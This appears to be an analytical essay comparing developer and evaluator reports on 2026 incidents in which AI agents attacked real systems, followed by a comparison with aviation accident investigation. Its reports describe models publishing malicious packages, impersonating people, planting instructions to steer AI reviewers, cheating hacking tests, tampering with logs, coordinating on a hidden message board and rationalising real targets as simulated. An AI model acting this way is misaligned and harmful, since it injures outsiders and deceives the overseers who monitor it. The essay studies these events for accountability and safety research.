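| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic summarised the hacking result as roughly 80% for Mythos 5 and roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier in this test, and the figures don't show steady progress. The sandbox results look more like progress. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 higher.

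Anthropic advised caution about the absolute rates. Another AI, acting as an auditor, ran the scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Nobody knows how often such impossible tasks come up in normal use.

In every harmful run, the model had correctly stated that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted the infrastructure as real but called the people bots or actors. This is a problem because it is hard to tell from a simulation whether a model has correctly noticed that it is in one or would persuade itself of the same thing on the real internet.

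### Corrections to the correction

A day after publishing its reassessment, Anthropic corrected two facts in it. It had written that PyPI took about 90 minutes to remove the malicious package, when it took less than an hour, and that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems, when it had got into only one. The July report had been about right on both points, though the reassessment was much better on causes.

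Anthropic handled these small corrections well, with a dated note at the end of the post, but it did not add a note about the large one. The July post still contains the "operational failure" verdict, which Anthropic has since withdrawn, and its only correction note, dated 3 August, is about the name of an evaluation. Someone who finds only the July post will get the old conclusion.

### OpenAI's updates on Hugging Face

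Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI updated its incident page to report limited use of four accounts on outside services, and later to explain that the AISI and Irregular incidents were separate and that its Astra model was not involved. Dubach defends this practice, arguing that a dated correction preserves a record of what an organisation knew and when, and that the real failure would be to change a claim silently.

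Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first disclosed the agents' secret message board on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research published their own 91-page report.

The outside report made the incident look much bigger. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack, whereas people had previously assumed one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also covered what the agents were trying to achieve. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents found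 a universal way to cheat on their hacking test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI and the outsiders reported on the incident in parallel, but their reports were not fully independent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outsiders' assessment informed the company's own analysis, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The outsiders worked at OpenAI's offices for only six days in total. They reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

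OpenAI also limited the period they could study. Fortune and Greenblatt give it as 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues list 26 June to 13 July. Both periods ended before OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. Readers depend on OpenAI's own report for how the company responded in the days afterwards. CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI engaged, validated some of the report's key findings.

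### Irregular's notices to its clients

Anthropic discovered the misconfiguration in Irregular's tests and told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet and attacked a real website. Irregular also communicated about related incidents involving other labs. Anthropic's notice probably prompted Irregular to check its other clients' runs, though neither company has said so.

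OpenAI published six days after the notice, while Irregular's audit was still unfinished. It passed on Irregular's finding that the incident had no known impact beyond the website's own data, and mentioned a planned white paper on running such tests safely. It also wrote that its model had attacked the site "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment".

Anthropic had made a very similar claim about its own models and withdrew it five weeks later. OpenAI may still be right about its model, but its post included no transcript or experiment that would let anyone check, and Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real in a similar situation.

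### What METR has been able to add

In July Anthropic was "in dialogue" with METR about a review, and by 9 September the two had signed an agreement. Anthropic said the agreement gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both agree. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but under the terms it described, Anthropic could refuse an extension.

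The eight weeks following that announcement ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December. The September reassessment is therefore still Anthropic's own account.

METR published other work on Anthropic in the meantime, mostly about Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's regular assessment of whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic released it in mid-August, between its two accounts of the break-ins. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) from ai.rud.is, Anthropic's report raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety filter.

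Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with the "low" rating, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. Even so, a careful reader of the public version would have been too reassured, and only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

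Under the older terms that applied to this review, Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the six evaluators could publish without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

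*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. It had redacted nothing from the earlier review, when it still had a veto. It probably redacted more after giving up the veto because METR had seen far more the second time. The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to how independent a review was, unless readers also know what the reviewer saw.

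METR could at least tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could also disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

### Speed, accuracy and the effect of a reviewer

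Publishing early had benefits. OpenAI's incomplete disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its records, and Irregular learned that its environment was faulty as a result of that search. If OpenAI had waited until its technical report on 26 August, Anthropic would probably have started looking a month later, and the organisations its models had broken into would have gone longer without knowing.

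Anthropic's first analysis missed an incident and reached a wrong verdict. Anthropic attributed the limits of that analysis to its wish to disclose quickly, which is a good explanation for the missing transcripts but a weaker one for the verdict. In July Anthropic had already quoted Mythos 5's reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and described how the model then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic had seen the main sign of biased reasoning and still chose the milder label. The experiments took weeks, but a company can publish what its model did, whom it affected and when, long before it can say what the model believed. Leaving that question open, as AISI did in its own first report, would have taken no extra time.

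It is harder to establish whether outside review caused the corrections. The fourth incident is the clearest case, because Anthropic itself says it found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR. Anthropic looked again because it had to hand over the records, before METR had found anything.

The METR review is less clearly linked to the changed verdict. Anthropic had already named both faults in its models on 31 August, when the review was still only planned. By then it had also had another month to work on the transcripts, and AISI had reported that Mythos 5 had done similar things in another test. Any of these could have changed Anthropic's mind without the METR review.

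An earlier exchange gives more reason to think that outside criticism prompted a revision. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, which METR thought did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then updated the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can compare the versions. But Anthropic might have revised the report anyway.

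These cases all come from two companies, and largely the same reviewer examined them. Companies that invite reviewers may also be the ones most willing to correct themselves. Separating the effect of outside review from that willingness would require similar incidents that no outsider examined, but if a developer never reopens its first account, there is no later account to compare it with.

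## Separate experiments on the same incident by the Institute and Anthropic

In August, AISI could not tell how far Mythos 5 had understood that it was attacking real people. On 23 October 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI published experiments on the question, and Anthropic published its own in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Together they are probably the fullest example so far of parallel reports by a government evaluator and a developer.

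### Who could read what

In the statement that Axios quoted on 4 August, Anthropic had already said that it looked forward to learning more with AISI while conducting its own investigation.

Both organisations then worked from the same transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues report that a small number of researchers at each organisation could analyse them unredacted, and a larger group could read copies with the sensitive details removed. AISI used the unredacted versions for all its results. The two organisations shared and discussed findings as they worked. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts and the access it needs for its own review.

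AISI wrote that Anthropic had done its analysis "independently", and Anthropic also called AISI's report independent. Each wrote its own text, but they compared notes before publishing, so "separate" is probably more accurate.

AISI did not say whether Anthropic saw its draft or could ask for changes, or how the two settled on a common publication date. METR puts this information at the top of its reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, listed what Anthropic was entitled to do to their text and what changed after its comments. AISI could have done the same in two or three sentences. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether, or how much, Anthropic influenced the wording or timing.

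AISI received the models' full written reasoning this time, and its new experiments weaken a point it made in August. In the July run, the smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning had apparently refused to continue, which AISI took as a sign of deception. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar refusals in 15% to 45% of their simulated reruns, depending on the model under test, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the July run was unusual.

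### AISI's edited notes

An agent that works for many hours produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the software occasionally replaces the older material with a summary, and the agent continues from there. Engineers call this compaction. It is useful to investigators because they can control what the agent remembers by editing the summary.

Järviniemi and colleagues used it as follows:

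1. They took the worst July run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and produced the summary.
2. They removed misleading wording. The original summary had called the real developers "personas", for instance, and AISI changed this to "people".
3. They added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated outright that the agent was on the live internet, or that the developers were not authorised targets. Others dealt with false clues, such as the fact that the project had turned up in a keyword search and matched the exercise only by coincidence.
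4. They either let the model resume for up to 50 turns, with a simulator making up the replies to its commands, or asked it directly about the target and the scope.

They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. With all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the developers. The model still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

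An outright prohibition stopped 22 of 25 runs, so it worked far better than any amount of evidence about who the target was. The other three runs did not stop, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% to 31%.

The test was somewhat unfair to the model, though. The edited summary, which AISI printed, still lists the malicious code change among the agent's ranked next steps. Mythos 5 was therefore reading a plan to attack and reasons not to attack in the same document, and some of its reasoning was about how to reconcile them. AISI acknowledged that scope rules would normally come in the prompt instead. It also counted preparing an attack as continuing one. These choices could make the model look more determined than it was, but they don't explain why Mythos 5 could give the correct answer about the same notes when asked.

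Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the seven in AISI's main comparison, only Opus 5.5 did not attack. The other six, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Mythos 5.1, frequently attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

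#### Bad reasons, all pointing the same way

AISI also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was fake. In the most common, Mythos 5 took a file named CLAUDE.md in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use Claude often have such a file. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a synthetic world, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. Models also argued circularly that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the target could not be a stranger.

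Every invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues recorded favoured continuing. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models, which makes incompetence an unlikely explanation. The model became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated as an attack proceeded. However, a classifier judged that the new information was evidence against a link with the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one.

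AISI concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in motivated reasoning, much the same fault Anthropic had called biased reasoning in September. AISI thought the model's most likely motive was to finish the task, but said this is hard to establish.

### One hundred invented exercises

Replaying one bad run doesn't show how common the behaviour is, so AISI also used a broader test. AISI had run this test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, and first described it in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, which Mythos 5 attempted in July, the attacker reaches its target through software the target relies on.

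Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through the test, which has 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise starts with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, and the tester then watches how far the model goes towards attacking an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
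| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might attack, and GPT-5.5's successors did attack more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because the model used up its available memory before the end in 153 of its 200 runs.

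GPT-6 Astra's behavior is hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might have behaved better on the real internet. AISI excluded it from the main analysis of the July run for this reason, but pointed out that its attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if everything was fake.

### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic relied mainly on edited replays, as it had for the PyPI incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic restarted the worst run from several points, without real internet access.

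The results depended heavily on where the replay started. In replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include a note that its actions might harm real people. In replays from the middle or late stages, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, or 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers.

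Anthropic hypothesizes that a kind of "momentum" kept the model going. AISI's results fit this, since its runs also began with the attack well under way and evidence about the target had almost no effect. Mythos 5 still carried on when AISI gave it a page or two of notes instead of the full history, so momentum apparently doesn't depend on having hundreds of previous actions in view.

The early and late replays do not isolate the effect of timing, however, because Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning in one case and the evidence about the developers in the other. A model may well be influenced more by a concern that appears in its own reasoning than by a fact it has read. Timing is probably the main factor, given how completely the late edits failed, but making the identical edit at several points would be a more convincing test.

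Anthropic considered the run about as serious overall as the PyPI upload. It judged the dishonesty worse, calling the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", and had not seen such social engineering of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. But the model had first tried permitted methods, and AISI's faulty instructions had made it "very difficult, if not impossible" to succeed with them.

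This mitigating factor is limited. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI gave Mythos 5 the faulty instructions in ten runs, and that the model tried the forbidden route anyway in seven of them. That route led to a simulated network, so using it would not have harmed anyone outside. In the worst run, the model apparently followed the mistaken rule, at least at first, and then targeted strangers.

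According to Anthropic, the run ended because the agent used up its token budget (the amount of text it was allowed to process). The agent was still pressing the maintainers at that point, which would mean that nobody at AISI stopped it.

#### The eight other runs

Anthropic also reviewed eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had acted outside the permitted scope. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the findings, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six runs. In five, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions to steer the reviewer. It also published a fake payment confirmation page to spread malware, put malware on a file-sharing service, and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. Neither organisation found that any of this had compromised a system.

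These runs make it harder to dismiss the attack on the open-source project as a freak result. AISI's October report mostly leaves them out because it concentrates on the most severe behaviour.

### Where the two reports meet

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | | |
| Does evidence that the targets are real stop Mythos 5 in mid-attack? | Almost never; it continued in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications | Almost never; it stopped in 5% of replays |
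| Which model behaves worst? | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |
| **Only one side looked** | | |
| Does a warning before the attack help? | No equivalent test | Yes; attacks fell from 83% to 13% |
| What happened in the other eight runs? | Outside the October report's focus | Password guessing, hidden instructions to AI reviewers, and other attempts |
| Do OpenAI's models do this? | Yes, GPT-6 Astra especially | Compared Mythos 5 with newer Anthropic models |
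| **Difference** | | |
| Why do newer Anthropic models attack less? | Could be better alignment or recognition of a test | Better training may have contributed |
| Did training encourage the bad reasoning? | Suspects so, on indirect evidence | Found no single root cause in September |
| Would monitoring catch it? | Fears that false reasoning will mislead monitors | The safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged it immediately |

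Anthropic and AISI differ on monitoring mostly in emphasis, because they have different monitors in mind. Anthropic was describing the safeguards on a product. AISI was worried about monitors that read a model's reasoning, and cited Anthropic's finding that such a monitor would have missed the PyPI upload.

The disagreement over training is more substantial. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supported it. In September, Anthropic had looked for this in its training records and found examples of biased reasoning, but they did not become more common as training went on. It took this to mean that its training tasks do not directly encourage such reasoning. Anthropic has the better evidence, since AISI had no access to the training data and said that its own case was indirect. However,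 AISI can't check Anthropic's conclusion without that access.

### Better training or a better eye for tests

Both organisations found that newer Anthropic models behave much better than Mythos 5. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's replays, none of the newer models, which included Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, started the attack in more than 13% of cases. Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may be part of the reason. AISI says the newer models are also better at noticing when someone is testing their alignment, and that it can't separate the two explanations. The two organisations differ mainly in how much credit they give the training.

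AISI's evidence comes from the 100 exercises. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the more recent Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers also read Opus 5.5's reasoning by hand in the replays of the July run and thought such suspicions partly explained its clean record.

Anthropic's best evidence is an experiment from September, in which it added more alignment exercises to a model's training. Biased reasoning fell on a test that had been kept out of training. This shows that the training had some effect, but the model could have learned to recognise that kind of test as well.

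The models' stated reasons lend Anthropic some support. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back in AISI's exercises, they mainly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful, as an aligned model should. However, a model that suspected an alignment researcher was reading would write the same reasons.

The problem is worse in more recent models. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The dispute with AISI depends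 on that estimate. One way to get it would be to suppress the model's internal sense of being tested and see whether the attacks come back. Anthropic is well placed to do this because it has access to the model's internals.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5 had high rates of harmful behavior in every test: 82% in Anthropic's September hacking exercise, 83% in Anthropic's early replays and 60% in AISI's 100 exercises. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs in the September exercise, but tried to deliver malicious code in only one of AISI's 300 runs. When AISI started it in the middle of the July attack, it frequently continued. These tests don't measure quite the same thing, since faking an identity was enough to count in September. Even so, the evidence seems strong that newer models rarely start such an attack, but not that they will stop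 one already under way.

### What simulations can't settle

Every experiment in both reports took place in a simulation, which will probably remain the normal way to study such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports, citing Anthropic, that AISI has committed to run these tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. The commitment is clearly right, but it means the July transcripts may for some time be the only evidence of how agents behave on the real internet during an AISI test.

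A test can overstate the danger if the model realises that the target is fake, because it may then attack something it would leave alone in reality. The test can also understate the danger, since a model may behave unusually well when it realises that researchers are testing its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues think overstatement is a small problem for Mythos 5, because only 9% of the replays of the July run show it considering whether its tool results were simulated. They are much less confident that understatement is a small problem in the newer models.

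They also recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation, because models say this on real systems too. Mythos 5 did so in July, and OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Anthropic was more cautious about such evidence in September, when it warned that its newer models' simulated attacks might not carry over to the real world.

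A low score is hard to interpret for a different reason. Anthropic researchers, writing about simulated audits in general, noted that one model may score lower than another partly because the testers haven't found the version of the set-up most likely to make it fail. AISI modelled its exercises on something Mythos 5 had done, so they may expose Mythos 5's weaknesses better than Opus 5.5's.

Both organisations also relied heavily on AI to produce and grade the results. A Claude model simulated the tool replies in Anthropic's longer replays, and Anthropic could not fully check its classifiers by hand. AISI's experiments lasted 50 turns in the July replays and 200 in the exercises, while the real attack lasted more than a day. All the work concerns hacking challenges, so the rates can't be applied to agents doing other tasks, such as booking travel or editing spreadsheets.

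### Two reports or one

Because the Institute and Anthropic each published their own text, readers can see that Anthropic leans towards training as the reason newer models attack less often, and that the Institute isn't yet persuaded. A joint report would have needed wording both could accept, probably something like "newer models attack less often, and several factors may contribute", which is true but tells readers very little. XenoSpectrum built much of its coverage around this difference between the two accounts.

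AISI could also write about Anthropic's competitors. Some of its most important results concern OpenAI's models, and Anthropic could hardly have co-signed a finding that GPT-6 Astra attacks outsiders in 32% of runs. OpenAI would have had good reason to object to that, and to Anthropic seeing its models' full reasoning. A joint report would probably have had to leave these results out, which would have made the July incident look more like a problem with one company.

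Working separately was also a useful check on error. Anthropic's early replays suggest that Mythos 5 responds to the possibility of harming people if it considers this before the attack has started. From AISI's replays alone, one might conclude that the model behaves the same whether or not its targets are real. Anthropic's result is more hopeful, and a possible remedy is to make agents consider third parties at the planning stage.

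The Institute and Anthropic duplicated some work. Both rebuilt the same run, edited what the model knew and tried newer models on it. The duplication is the easiest objection to answer, because it produced the finding that deserves the most confidence, that Mythos 5 hardly ever stops in the middle of an attack.

A more serious problem is that the two reports contain many similar-looking percentages with different meanings, which a journalist could not sort out in an afternoon. In AISI's replays of the July run, "attack" includes preparation, but the headline figure for its 100 exercises counts only exercises with an attempt to deliver malicious code. Even the basic counts are easy to mix up. XenoSpectrum warned its readers that the ten runs with unsanctioned actions were not the same as Mythos 5's ten runs with faulty instructions.

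The most important problem is that the agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it seems. The two groups discussed their findings before publication, and AISI's diagnosis of motivated reasoning followed one that Anthropic had already published. They also used closely related tools. AISI ran its simulations on its own version of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released on its alignment blog in 2025. Opus 5, an Anthropic model, was the auditor in these simulations and classified the results, including its own. If Opus 5 is systematically bad at recognising some kind of attack or excuse, both reports could contain the same mistake, and discussion between the two groups would not reveal it.

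None of this suggests that Anthropic softened AISI's findings. AISI published harsher conclusions about the newer models than Anthropic did, on the same day and with Anthropic's cooperation. But an evaluator could, with little effort, make its agreement with the developer more informative. Each side could write down and date its provisional conclusions before they first exchange findings, and publish those conclusions afterwards. The evaluator could have a different company's model grade a sample of its runs. The two could also sign a short list of facts, such as the number of runs, which ones had the faulty prompt and how each ended, and leave everything else to their separate reports.

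## Aviation: manufacturers help investigate accidents but do not write the findings

When an airliner crashes, the company that built it usually understands the aircraft better than the investigators do, but it also stands to lose a lot if they blame the design. Accident investigators have worked with manufacturers for decades. They let the manufacturer's engineers handle evidence and dispute the draft report, but a government body decides the cause. AISI and Anthropic had to improvise a similar arrangement in 2026.

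### What Annex 13 requires

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for cross-border investigations in *Annex 13*. Its member countries must follow the annex's standards or notify ICAO that they don't, but some provisions are only recommendations.

An investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and investigators must keep it separate from any proceedings about blame or liability. This is partly because people may stop talking openly to investigators if cockpit recordings and witness statements are used for other purposes. For the same reason, the public never hears cockpit audio, and investigators can't release the names of those involved.

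The country where the crash happened normally runs the investigation, through a body independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. That body must have unrestricted access to the evidence. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each send a representative. For a Boeing aircraft, the United States is the country of both design and manufacture.

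A manufacturer takes part in an investigation only through advisers. It proposes them to its own country's representative, who supervises them. As advisers, Boeing's engineers can examine wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, help read the flight recorders and attend meetings where investigators discuss causes. In return, they must hand over everything relevant and disclose nothing about the investigation without the consent of the country running it.

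Publication then goes as follows:

1. For accidents that attract a lot of public attention, the investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days. It gives established facts and describes the progress of the investigation. They may consult the other countries first, but they don't have to.
2. They send a draft of the final report to the countries entitled to take part, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. Until ICAO revised the annex in 2024, the standard period was 60 days.
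3. If comments arrive in time, the investigators must either amend the report to include their substance or, if the commenting country wants this, append them.
4. They publish the final report, if possible within 12 months. If they miss that target, they publish a progress statement on every anniversary of the accident.

The rule most worth copying for AI is that investigators must either amend the report in response to a comment or append the comment to it. This lets them disagree with a comment without leaving it out. ICAO also restricts appendices to technical points on which the two sides failed to agree, so commenters can't use them for publicity. If no comments arrive in time, the investigators publish the report anyway, unless the countries concerned have agreed to a longer period.

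Sixty days is a long time in AI, though. A developer that had a draft for two weeks could ask for six more weeks and stay within the limit, even if it planned to release its next model in the meantime.

A manufacturer has less right than its government to have its comments included in the report. ICAO recommends, but does not require, that investigators send the draft to the manufacturer through its government. Investigators must amend the report or append the comments only when the comments come from a country. So if Boeing objects to a finding, its objection is guaranteed to appear only if the American representative adopts it. This should filter out weak and self-serving objections, provided that the government isn't too close to the company.

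ICAO also has a partial remedy when the investigating country stays silent. If that country publishes neither the final report nor the anniversary statements within a reasonable time, another participating country can ask to publish the safety issues itself. If it gets no reply within 30 days, it should go ahead. The investigating country can still block publication by refusing the request.

### The NTSB's party system

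The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States and represents the country in investigations abroad. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees for roughly 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. It handles this workload by making outside organisations "parties" to an investigation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, is automatically a party. The NTSB chooses the others, only from organisations with useful expertise.

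Companies sign a form before joining an NTSB investigation. In it, the NTSB describes participation as a privilege that "confers no rights or benefits", and bars lawyers, insurers and anyone pursuing a claim from taking part. The companies' engineers work alongside NTSB staff to establish the facts. Until the final report comes out, they may not release investigative information, even off the record, without the NTSB's express approval.

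The parties' role ends when the analysis starts. The NTSB (2024) told Boeing in a letter that "no outside entities participate in our analysis". The international rules are less strict and allow foreign representatives to join discussions of causes.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), any company whose products were involved in an accident may propose findings, a probable cause and safety recommendations in writing. The NTSB must receive the proposals before it schedules the board meeting on the case. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) retains a section on such proposals. Only the board members vote on the cause. The submissions go into the public docket, so a reader can compare the conclusions Boeing proposed with those the NTSB reached.

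#### RAND's criticism

A company that helps investigate an accident can influence the findings long before the NTSB votes on them. *Safety in the Skies*, a 1999 study for the NTSB by the research organisation RAND, found that the agency's staff were overstretched and depended heavily on the parties for technical knowledge, especially in complex accidents. Those parties often expected to be sued over the crash. RAND thought this made the system potentially unreliable and recommended that the NTSB draw more on independent experts, such as those at universities and government laboratories.

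The NTSB has kept the party system. In its 2024 letter to Boeing, it defended the system as the most effective process for major accidents and stressed that it alone determines the cause. That is a good response to the charge that companies write the findings, but a weaker one to RAND's criticism, because excluding Boeing from the analysis doesn't help if the analysts never learned which test to ask Boeing for. However, excluding the manufacturer from the whole investigation would leave investigators knowing even less.

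### EgyptAir 990: two countries and two causes

On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767, dived into the Atlantic off Massachusetts, killing all 217 people on board. The crash occurred in international waters, so Egypt, where the aircraft was registered, was responsible for the investigation. The Egyptian government, which owned the airline, delegated it to the NTSB, an agency of the manufacturer's country.

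In March 2002, the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs but did not determine why he made them. Egypt's civil aviation authority disagreed in its own report. It denied that he had deliberately dived the aircraft and thought a mechanical fault in the elevators (the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down) was a plausible cause. The NTSB had tested various elevator faults and found none that matched the recorded flight.

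After Egypt handed over the investigation, it could dispute the NTSB's conclusion but could not stop the agency from publishing it or make the agency soften its finding on the cause. The public record therefore contains two incompatible explanations, each of which suited the industry of the country that wrote it. The NTSB's is better supported because the agency checked the alternatives against the flight recorder. Readers can see this because the two countries did not have to negotiate a joint text.

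### Ethiopian Airlines 302: comments left out of the report

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) shows how much such an investigation relies on the manufacturer. Ethiopia ran the investigation and took the flight recorders to France, where the French investigation bureau, the BEA, read them out. Boeing took part in reading the data recorder, though the report lists only the NTSB as an observer for the voice recorder. Investigators needed a Boeing document, which the NTSB supplied, to convert the raw data into usable measurements. The data recorder had no channel for MCAS, so they had to infer when it was active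 from other signals, such as the flap position and the speed at which the stabiliser moved.

The dispute was about the pilots. In 2021 the NTSB commented on Ethiopia's first draft, mainly because it thought the draft neglected human factors. It found the revised draft insufficient too, so it sent longer comments and asked Ethiopia to append them. The final report contained only a link to an older version of the comments. On the day it received the report, the NTSB took what it called "the unusual step" of publishing the current comments on its own website (NTSB, 2022).

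The second breach was arguably worse. According to the NTSB (2023), Ethiopia added new material after the last draft and published it without giving the Americans a chance to review it. The final report blamed the bad sensor readings on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor, and said it had given Ethiopia evidence of this, which the report left out. The NTSB also called a finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, since Boeing had sent the information to airlines four months before the crash. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the lack of a review "unprecedented" (The Jakarta Post, *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report*, 2023).

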